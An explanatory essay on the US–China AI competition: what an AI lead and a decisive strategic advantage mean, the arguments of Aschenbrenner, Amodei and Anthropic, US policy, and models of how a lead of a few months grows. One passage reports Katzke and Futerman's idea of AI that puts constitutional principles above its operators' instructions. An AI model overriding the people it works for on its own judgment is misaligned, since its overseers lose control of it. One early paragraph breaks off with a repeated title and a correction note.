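# Should the United States race for an AI lead if superintelligence may not be decisive?

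## What do an AI lead and decisive strategic advantage mean?

The United States and China compete in artificial intelligence (AI) for economic strength, military power and influence over other countries. American politicians and company leaders often describe the competition as a race that their country must win. The strongest version of their argument is that the first country to control AI far more capable than any yet built could overpower every other country. Scholars disagree about whether AI could give one large, nuclear-armed state that much advantage over another, partly because they use the same terms in different ways.

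### Superintelligence, leads and racing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work, from programming to planning, at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest it might stand as far above people as people stand above frogs or field mice. They also think it could follow AGI quickly, because AI that can do the work of AI researchers could help build its own successor, a process called recursive self-improvement.

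Other writers define these terms differently. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reserves the term AGI for systems that equal the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that has not become law, defines superintelligence much more broadly, as any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks or that is able to disempower humanity. Software of ordinary human competence could meet the first of those criteria, and it is hard to see how that alone would let a country dominate the world. Claims about what superintelligence would do for its owner therefore depend heavily on the definition used.

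Building any of these systems takes compute, the computing power (mainly advanced chips) that developers use to train and run AI. Compute has grown exponentially since 2012, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Chips are physical goods, so a government can restrict their export in a way that it cannot restrict an idea.

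A lead is the number of months by which one country's best AI is ahead of another's. If American developers reach some level of ability in January and Chinese developers reach it in July, the American lead is six months. A lead is different from the capability ratio, which is how much more capable the leader's AI is at a given moment. With a six-month lead, that ratio may be close to one when progress is slow and much higher when progress is fast.

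The ratio is also harder to define. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs. Their progress has been roughly linear on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is a logarithm of playing strength. Calling one system "twice as intelligent" as another means little without a chosen scale. A lead in months is more robust because anyone can check when a follower matched the leader's earlier score on a given test, though the answer may differ between tests.

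A government can want an AI lead without racing for one. It races when its overriding aim is to build more capable AI than a rival's as fast as possible, at the expense of caution or agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a racing government as one that avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow those of its competitors. A government that blocks chip exports to a rival while holding its own companies to strict safety rules wants to be ahead, but it is not racing. Katzke and Futerman make a similar distinction in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They judged that the dominant American aim at the time was a general technological advantage over China, which a country can pursue without rushing to build superintelligence.

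### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He meant a superiority in technology and other means "sufficient to enable" a project or state "to achieve complete world domination". For a country today, that means a lead large enough to dominate every rival, including those with nuclear weapons.

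A decisive strategic advantage requires much more than being the strongest. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that it depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It also distinguishes the ability to dominate from the ability to destroy. The United States and Russia can each devastate the other with nuclear weapons, but neither can dictate how the other governs itself.

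Some later definitions are stricter than Bostrom's. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* requires *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023)

(Correction: the last paragraph above broke off with a repeated title. Please delete it; the text continues here.)

Some later definitions are stricter than Bostrom's. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires the holder to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that the leader can consolidate its position indefinitely. A country might satisfy Bostrom's wording for a few months and fail both stricter tests.

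An advantage that isn't decisive can still be worth a great deal. Mateusz, a researcher at the think tank Convergence Analysis, describes a United States that could win a war against a large hostile alliance, but only with sizeable losses, which would give it strong reasons not to fight. A country might also gain enough bargaining power to force a concession over trade or a disputed border, but not to dictate terms on everything. Or it may grow richer. Katzke and Futerman point out that gains from AGI might come from its diffusion through an economy, and a country that was second to build AGI could be first to use it well.

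Mateusz uses Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq to show that superior power can fall far short of control. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in all three wars but failed to get the political outcome it wanted. These wars are imperfect evidence about superintelligence, which might create a far wider gap in power, and their outcomes partly reflect how much the United States was willing to sacrifice. But China has nuclear weapons, which none of those opponents had.

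Nobody knows how capable AI would have to be to confer a decisive advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the necessary level of intelligence among its open research questions. Katzke and Futerman say that military capability would have to advance too fast for rivals to keep up, and that the new capability would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single level of AI capability would be enough. They imagine a scale on which a country at level 30 could dominate a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29. On this view, the size of the lead matters more than reaching a particular level first.

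### The racing argument in five premises

Advocates of racing seldom set out their whole argument. Drawing on the assumptions that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Mateusz identify, one can state it as five premises:

1. Superintelligence is feasible soon.
2. Whoever has it first gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A rival will get there first unless the United States races.
4. That outcome would be much worse than an American victory.
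5. Racing improves the American odds at an acceptable price.

The word "soon" matters because a distant prize gives little reason to hurry. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many estimates have since moved earlier. The survey question describes something closer to AGI than to superintelligence, so the premise also depends on getting from AGI to superintelligence.

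The claim about decisive advantage also implicitly assumes that a country can control the superintelligence it builds. If it cannot, it gains nothing from building superintelligence first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore write of "successfully controlling" AGI while competitors do not.

American actions partly determine whether a rival would reach superintelligence first. Mateusz warns that an American crash programme could provoke the Chinese programme it was meant to beat. If China would race regardless, this objection doesn't apply.

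"Much worse" can mean worse for Americans or worse for the world. An American official may care mainly about national security, which a hostile state with the power to dominate everyone would threaten. The moral version of the claim also requires that people elsewhere would fare better under American dominance.

Deciding whether a lead is worth the risks of racing requires comparing racing with the alternatives, including negotiated limits. An arms race can leave both sides worse off even when one gains ground on the other. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers: a rival may overtake the racer, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that the assumptions behind racing make it dangerous, since a rival has reason to stop the other side from building a weapon worth racing for.

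If superintelligence would not give a decisive advantage, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not call the competition a race, because a race needs a finish line. They note that there is no such thing as a GDP race. They accept that progress in AI would still bring substantial benefits against competitors, so their point is more about how to use the word "race" than about whether a government should hurry.

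Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, prefers to speak of winning "the AI future", which includes spreading AI through society as well as building good models. Sam Roggeveen, who quotes him in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, compares AI with the atomic bomb. He argues that being first mattered greatly during the Second World War, but that it is less clear that coming second made much difference in the Cold War. So the value of a lead may depend on the conflict in which a country holds it.

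### Three paths for capability

How much advantage a lead gives a country depends on how AI progresses. Under steady growth, capability rises by a similar proportion each year. A follower six months behind stays six months behind, and the ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's stays the same.

In the compounding case, AI speeds up its own improvement so much that the leader's advantage in capability grows. The follower may still reach each stage six months after the leader, but AI now improves more in each six months. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading system and one a few months behind in this way.

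In the levelling-off case, capability approaches a ceiling, or further effort brings smaller and smaller returns. The leader slows down first and followers catch up. Progress can also level off for political reasons. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* describes a world in which international treaties halt progress before anyone gains a decisive advantage.

One path can turn into another. In Ord's sketch, AI first improves at the pace of human research, then accelerates as machines take over the research, then grows at a fast but constant rate, and finally flattens out. A country's lead could therefore become more valuable for a time and then shrink.

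How high the ceiling on AI capability is and how fast AI approaches it are separate questions. The ceiling could come from limits such as those of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. The speed depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Better software around an existing model may take seconds to design, better training methods may take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines may take decades.

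If AI capability has a ceiling, it may be above or below the level needed for dominance. If it is below, no country gains a decisive advantage from AI capability, however fast AI advances. If it is above, a leader might reach the level needed for dominance and act before its rivals catch up, even though everyone would later reach the same plateau. Fast progress could make the gap wide but brief, while slow progress would give rivals time to copy, negotiate or attack. Predicting that AI will level off therefore doesn't answer the argument for racing unless the prediction includes where and when.

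Official scenarios do not settle the matter either. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out three trajectories, in which AI by 2030 outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most humans at most tasks, or outperforms experts at virtually all tasks. The report does not assign them probabilities, and they describe AI's abilities only as of 2030. Slow progress until then would be compatible with AI reaching a very high ceiling much later.

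To decide whether the United States should race for an AI lead, we need to estimate how large a lead could grow and whether even a very large one could overcome nuclear deterrence. We also need to weigh the value of being some months ahead, if followers catch up, against the risks of war and unsafe AI that racing brings. Finally, we need to establish whether the case for racing depends on decisive advantage, since a country may want a lead for its security, wealth or bargaining power without expecting to dominate anyone.

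## Why do American officials and companies say the country must win?

Some people who say America must win the AI race believe superintelligence would let its owner dominate every rival. Others want a lead for reasons that assume much less, such as military strength, protection from cyberattack, exports or a say in the rules for AI. Both groups talk about winning a race, so it helps to sort their arguments by what each assumes.

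### The argument from decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a detailed and widely read case in June 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that countries with superintelligence will "wield complete dominance" over those without it. He argues that a country with superintelligence could run billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones, and that they might make a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade. Once robots could do physical work, the leader could also build the new weapons in enormous numbers, in an economy growing by perhaps tens of percent a year.

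Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much better technology matters in battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage. He thinks a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow progress, but he argues that superintelligence wouldn't need godlike powers to give a decisive advantage.

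The Gulf War showed that guided weapons and better sensors can beat a larger army. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore also depends on his explicit claim that superintelligence could find and disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them.

His argument also depends on a rival that could get there first. In 2024 Aschenbrenner argued that China still had a chance, though many Americans thought export controls on chips had ended it. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, a standard AI chip of a few years earlier, and in ten years China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. American labs were also so poorly secured that he expected Chinese spies to steal the key algorithms, or even a finished model.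 The risk of theft is a better argument for securing the labs than for moving faster, since a faster American programme would also give spies more to steal.

Aschenbrenner says his fear of a Chinese victory rests on more than a belief that American values are better. He is unsure which values are right, so he supports democracy as a system that can correct its mistakes. A dictator with superintelligence could make correction impossible by replacing soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse orders, with robots that always obey. Aschenbrenner also rejects an early treaty, because either side could gain a huge edge by secretly breaking it. He would offer China a deal only once an American victory was certain. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the technology's peaceful benefits, and China would accept limits on the technology.

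Two years later, Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared the essay's date-specific forecasts with what happened and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. That record makes Aschenbrenner more credible as a forecaster of AI progress, but it does not test his claim about how an AI lead would affect a war.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. The Manhattan Project was the crash programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Commission defines AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. To pursue it, Congress would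 fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multi-year contracts, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders.

The recommendation lists actions for Congress but includes no explanation of why being first would matter so much. The comparison with the atomic bomb implies that it would matter because AGI would be a single invention that changes the balance of power at once. Katzke and Futerman consider that kind of sudden leap necessary for a decisive advantage.

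Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers a coalition of democracies to a purely national effort. He proposed this "entente" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), crediting the idea to a draft from the RAND Corporation, a think tank. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a plan in which allied countries would build AI quickly while keeping the most important chips from their rivals. Authoritarian governments could then become liberal democracies and share in AI's economic benefits, or face a coalition with a superior, AI-enhanced military. Katzke and Futerman quote his hopes for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

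A nuclear-armed government is unlikely to give up its political system because a rival has somewhat better AI. China would probably take the offer seriously only if its rival's advantage were close to decisive. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

Amodei has since described the advantage more concretely. In a co-written *Wall Street Journal* article in January 2025, Amodei (2025) predicted that by 2027 AI would be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses. Ten million could work on military strategy, ten million on making drones, ten million on weapons research, and so on. He thinks a country three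 years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

Three years is a long time in this competition, since Anthropic estimates that the United States currently leads by "at least several months". Amodei argues that a short lead could compound into a long one. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he warns that the leader could gain a "runaway advantage". He also thinks that selling China chips and chipmaking tools could end with China conquering the United States.

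In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower AI development but still wanted to preserve the American lead. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics would stop mattering. Amodei's picture of 100 million geniuses partly answers him, because some of them would work on manufacturing and logistics. But it leaves open how long factories and armies would take to put the geniuses' ideas into practice.

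### Arguments that need less

Anthropic also makes a more modest case for a lead. *2028*, its May 2026 policy paper, compares two possible futures. In one, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), and American AI ends up one to two years ahead. In the other, it does neither, and China stays nearly level. The company objects to calling the competition a "race" because the word can falsely suggest a finish line, after which one side has won for good. It expects an ongoing contest for advantage.

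One reason to want to lead in such a contest is ordinary military advantage, which a country can value even if it doesn't expect to be able to disarm its rival. Anthropic says that China's armed forces already buy commercial AI, including models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It expects that a government could field a new AI skill in targeting or swarm coordination within weeks. That seems plausible for a software update to existing drones, but much less so for a new kind of weapon, which has to be tested and manufactured.

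The cyber argument has the best evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws on its own and chain them into attacks. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

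A lead of a few months clearly helps here, because defenders can use the time to find and repair flaws before an attacker has the same tool. The benefit depends on what they do with that time, since any flaw still unrepaired when the follower catches up becomes a target.

Anthropic argues that the need for large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else limits today's dictatorships, and that powerful AI could do that work instead. The company points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. Amodei adds that the danger exists even if no country takes over the world. Several powers could hold each other in check, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, while each used AI to make its own population powerless.

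The essay *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* questions what this has to do with American security, arguing that authoritarianism is internal to a country and does not make it a threat to others. Amodei himself accepts that Chinese citizens are the most likely victims. Anthropic answers that China exports its surveillance technology to other autocrats and hacks foreign governments and companies.

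An American lead would not stop the Chinese government from using AI for surveillance, since it could keep using models a year or two behind the best. Withholding chips might limit how much of this AI it could run. The repression argument therefore supports export controls more strongly than it supports faster development in the United States.

Anthropic also expects the countries that build the most advanced AI to shape the rules for its use. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly thinks the main danger to AI safety is another country writing the world's standards, Transformer reports. This argument assumes that other countries follow whoever has the best models. They might instead follow whoever sells the cheapest adequate ones. In Anthropic's own pessimistic scenario, Chinese companies gain influence over poorer countries this way.

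The economic argument has the same complication. Better AI should speed up research and attract customers, but only if businesses and public services use it. Anthropic's separate "fronts" of the competition include domestic adoption, worldwide distribution, and a country's ability to stay politically stable while AI transforms its economy. The company concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), likewise covers how AGI could reduce Washington's or Beijing's power as well as add to it.

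Finally, a lead might give the United States bargaining power. Anthropic expects a large lead to help in negotiations over trade and AI governance, and thinks talks with China about AI safety would go best if the United States had one. It also argues that a comfortable lead leaves more room for caution.

None of these arguments requires a final victory, but Anthropic's partly relies on a lead that compounds. It says that an advantage in compute leads to better algorithms and then to "a durable lead in AI itself". In its optimistic scenario, the lead also attracts allies and talent, who then extend it, and the cycle repeats. If followers can copy the leader cheaply, a lead in models would be worth less and Americans would have to keep working to maintain it.

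| Reason for wanting a lead | What it assumes | Does it survive without decisive advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Dominating every rival, or stopping a rival from doing so | Superintelligence can overcome all defences, including nuclear forces | No |
| Making authoritarian states democratise | They cannot safely refuse the coalition's terms | Probably not |
| A better military balance | Armed forces can turn better AI into usable weapons before the rival catches up | Yes |
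| Cyber defence | Defenders get the new tools first and fix flaws in time | Yes |
| Limiting repression | The lead, or the chip controls behind it, reduces what autocracies can do with AI | Yes, but it mainly supports chip controls |
| Setting rules and standards | Other countries follow the maker of the best AI | Yes |
| Growth and exports | The best models also become the most widely used | Yes, but adoption may matter more |
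| Bargaining power | China wants what the United States can offer or withhold | Yes |

The arguments that hold up give the least reason to hurry regardless of risk. Almost any risk can look acceptable if winning means world domination, but better cyber defence or more exports justify much less risk.

### What the government has adopted

The idea of decisive advantage influenced American policy before Donald Trump's second term. According to Transformer, officials under President Biden came to believe that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance. Their main tool was the supply of chips, and in October 2022 the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Tarun Chhabra, who held a technology post in the Biden White House, later joined Anthropic. In Senate testimony for the company,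 Chhabra (2025) called access to these chips and machines the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap.

President Trump kept the language of racing but changed much of the policy. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the statement that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Its main measures are to remove regulations, discourage states from passing their own, speed up the construction of AI infrastructure and get government agencies, above all the Defense Department, to buy more AI. Dominance in the plan largely means worldwide adoption of American technology. David Sacks, then the lead White House adviser on AI, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction.

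These two ideas of winning lead to opposite policies on chips. If the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest, selling advanced chips to China brings a rival closer to that dominance. If the aim is market share, refusing to sell them gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own chips. Amodei compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

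The Action Plan comes closer to racing in the strict sense on regulation, because it removes rules for the sake of speed. Sacks defended the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI by saying that the order had held back American companies with no regard for whether China would hold back its own.

Axios (2025) reported bipartisan support in Washington for outcompeting China, and little interest in regulating the AI industry. In June 2026 Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI. The same week, Senator Jim Banks described the competition as an economic, a national security and a "moral" race, and Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compared America to a superhero and China to a supervillain (Quaggin, 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*). In mid-September President Trump published a burst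 of posts on Truth Social about the importance of winning the AI race. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, took his side. Officials who use such slogans rarely specify what the country would win, so it is hard to tell which of them expect a decisive advantage and which simply want America to be stronger and richer than China.

### Who profits from the argument

Many of the people who warn about losing to China stand to make money if the government believes them. Transformer traces this back to at least 2017, when Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American companies in areas such as facial recognition would put them behind Chinese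 ones.

Companies that sell to the armed forces have made similar arguments. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Investors have also used competition with China to argue against regulation. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan, including as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essay. The fund now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly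 in energy, chips and data centres.

Anthropic has an interest in the controls it supports, which would weaken its Chinese competitors, and it sells AI to the American government. The Decoder reports that some critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. Fortune valued the combined stake of Anthropic's seven co-founders at $200 billion in October 2026, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also has close links with Anthropic, the article says. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy when it backed some of the research groups that shaped President Biden's policy.

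Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, says America wins by selling its technology abroad, while Anthropic says America wins by withholding chips from China. Each position suits the company that holds it. That doesn't make either position false, but it is a good reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake, particularly on what China is doing, which few members of Congress can check for themselves.

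### Who would control the winning system?

The moral case for an American victory is that the United States is a liberal democracy. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by such a country would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, but they doubt that the United States would remain a liberal democracy if it won. AI that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could also defeat any American institution. Very few people would control it, perhaps the managers of one company, the leader of a government project or a part of the national security establishment, and this would make a coup far more likely to succeed.

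Katzke and Futerman think racing adds to this danger because developers would have to work quickly, in secret and without consulting the public. AI that was safe for a democracy would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. Nobody has yet worked out how to build or oversee such a system, which would involve law and political philosophy as well as engineering. If it proved impossible to limit the power of whoever controlled the AI, Katzke and Futerman think the best remaining outcome might be an enlightened despotism.

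Advocates of racing recognize that the winner might misuse its power. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone with superintelligence would feel a "terrible temptation" to crush opposition, and hopes that the wisdom of the framers of the US Constitution will prevail. Amodei's list of those who might misuse powerful AI to seize power puts the Chinese Communist Party first and democratic governments second, and also includes AI companies. Democracies normally rely on many people to carry out orders, some of whom will refuse unlawful ones, but an army of drones might need only a handful of operators.

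Amodei replies that democracies can build in checks. He would forbid governments to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he proposes banning the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the country. Those meant for foreign wars would have to respond to courts and legislation, perhaps through an off switch held by judges or a legal review panel. Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, would have a right to advice from AI at least as capable as the government's. AI companies would also need stronger internal checks, like the independent trust Anthropic set up to hold it to its mission.

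These proposals give Americans a better chance than people would have under a government without independent courts or competitive elections. That supports the claim that an American victory would be less bad than a Chinese one, but the checks might not hold, and most do not yet exist. Many would need new laws, and Amodei says Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely. He also says some democracies are already letting their safeguards erode.

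The objection is strongest against people who believe superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. If it could overwhelm a nuclear-armed state, Congress and the courts probably could not restrain the people who controlled it. The people controlling American AI would have much less power over their fellow citizens if it were only somewhat better than everyone else's, although they could still misuse it for surveillance.

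Domestic checks would also do little to protect people in other countries. Amodei's coalition would leave each member in charge of its own affairs, but countries outside it would have no such guarantee. China would have to trust Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference when no court or army could make the United States keep it.

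## Can a lead of a few months become overwhelming?

A lead of a few months could become overwhelming if AI progress speeds up enough while the lead lasts. If progress is steady, the leader's advantage stays the same size, and if progress nears a ceiling, the advantage almost disappears.

### Six months on three growth paths

Suppose American developers are six months ahead, and Chinese developers repeat every step exactly six months later. Let A be the leader's capability on some agreed scale, and t the time in years.

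On the exponential path, capability doubles every six months, so A = 2^(2t). The follower is six months behind, so the leader is always twice as capable.

Hyperbolic growth is a common model of the compounding case. The leader's capability is A = 1/(T − t), where T is the date at which capability would become infinite, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A follower half a year behind has capability 1/(T − t + 0.5), so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 1 + 0.5/(T − t), with time measured in years.

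In the levelling-off case, growth follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which also starts by doubling every six months but then flattens towards a ceiling. If K is the ceiling and t is measured from the moment the leader reaches half of K, then A = K/(1 + 2^(−2t)). The ratio is 2 minus the fraction of the ceiling that the leader has reached.

| Growth path | Point on the path | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
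|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Any time | 2 |
| Hyperbolic | One year before T | 1.5 |
| Hyperbolic | One month before T | 7 |
| Hyperbolic | One week before T | 27 |
| Logistic | Far below the ceiling | Almost 2 |
| Logistic | Half the ceiling | 1.5 |
| Logistic | 90% of the ceiling | 1.1 |
| Logistic | 99% of the ceiling | 1.01 |

The size of today's gap is weak evidence of which path AI is on. On the hyperbolic path, the leader is less than twice as capable as the follower until six months before T, so for a long time its advantage looks smaller than it would under steady growth. The gap widens almost entirely in the last few weeks. On the logistic path, the gap is widest while the ceiling is still far away.

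Growth can't stay hyperbolic all the way to T, when capability would become infinite. Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models believes that will happen, and he treats T as a sign that something outside the model must take over first. A lead can also become enormous without hyperbolic growth. Ord imagines AI research running ten times as fast while the curve keeps its shape. In the exponential example, six months would then contain ten doublings instead of one, and the ratio would rise from 2 to 1,024.

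The practical effect of such a ratio depends on the scale used to measure AI, and even on one scale it can be trivial for some uses and overwhelming for others. Ord's example of a scale is the average time an AI works before making a mistake. A system that fails once in 2,700 hours is 27 times as good on this measure as one that fails once in 100 hours. If failures occur at random, both would finish at least 99% of one-hour tasks without a mistake. On a 160-hour task, roughly a month's work, the better system would succeed about 94% of the time and the worse one about 20%.

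The calculation also assumes that the follower stays exactly six months behind. Copying and theft could shorten the lead, while a follower with fewer chips might need longer to repeat each step.

### What could a leader do in six months?

Now suppose that some fixed level of AI capability is enough to dominate every rival. On all three paths, the leader reaches that level six months before the follower, unless the ceiling is below it. Only the leader has that capability during those six months, whatever the ratio between the two. The outcome then depends on how much the leader can do before the follower reaches that level too.

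A fixed level of AI capability would most plausibly be enough to overwhelm a rival when the leader needs one particular result, such as a way through a defence that nobody can repair in time. This is much less plausible when two AI systems compete directly. Once the follower's AI reaches 99% of the capability ceiling, the leader's can be only about 1% more capable, and the follower can use its own AI to defend itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubt that any single level would be enough applies most strongly to direct competition.

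*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a way to estimate how much research could fit into a lead of a few months. It estimates that making a century of technological progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over those ten years. In its conservative scenario, effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, or fivefold a year.

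If technology advanced by a century per decade, six months would contain about five years of ordinary progress, well short of the 20 to 30 years that Aschenbrenner thinks separated the two sides in the Gulf War. Fitting 20 years into six months would require 40 times the ordinary pace. This is roughly consistent with Aschenbrenner's own view that a lead of a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly.

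The value of a lead also depends on when it occurs. If research effort grows fivefold a year, it only slightly more than doubles in six months. The first country to build AI as good as human researchers would therefore gain much less from its first six months than from a six-month lead several years later.

Some research needs very little besides computers. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, produced results in one year that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate would have taken laboratories 80 years of experiments. But AlphaFold's output was information, and Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. The leading country could probably find software flaws or write better battle plans within weeks, but six months is a short time to build a new kind of weapon in large numbers. Whether software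 alone could overcome a nuclear-armed rival is a separate question.

The leader would also have to recognise that it had reached the necessary level, and trust its AI enough to act. It might not know how far behind the follower was. A government that expected a six-month window could spend much of it testing its AI, or act without testing because it feared the window was about to close.

The leader could instead use its AI to build better AI. If that sped up progress, the leader would be much further ahead by the time the follower reached the leader's original level.

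### When does AI progress speed itself up?

Feedback alone doesn't guarantee runaway growth. Better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, yet it has taken more and more researchers to keep chips improving. Runaway growth depends on whether each improvement in AI adds more to research than the next improvement requires.

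Economists have a standard model for this, which Ord applies to AI. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it can do on a given number of chips. The model is:

Rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that measures how productive that labour is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers working at once usually achieve less than twice as much. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

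With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this model slows over time. AI changes that because better software also means more labour. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips C, then L = C × A, and the rate of improvement becomes proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Growth is hyperbolic if that exponent is above 1, meaning λ is greater than β.

Researchers usually express this condition as a single number, r = λ/β, which measures how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose r is 2 and, for simplicity, there is no duplication. Doubling cumulative research makes AI four times as efficient, so the same chips can run four times as many automated researchers. The next doubling of research takes twice as much work, but a workforce four times as large finishes it in half the time. If r is 0.5, the workforce grows only 1.4-fold and each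 doubling takes longer than the last. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) judged it plausible that r was high enough for hyperbolic growth, but found the evidence inconclusive. Estimates still fall on both sides of 1, the threshold for such growth. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists published central estimates from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. His own estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, which includes everything from a rapid slowdown to a rapid explosion. He divides the logarithm of annual growth in AI efficiency (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of annual growth in research staff at leading companies (about 2.4-fold).

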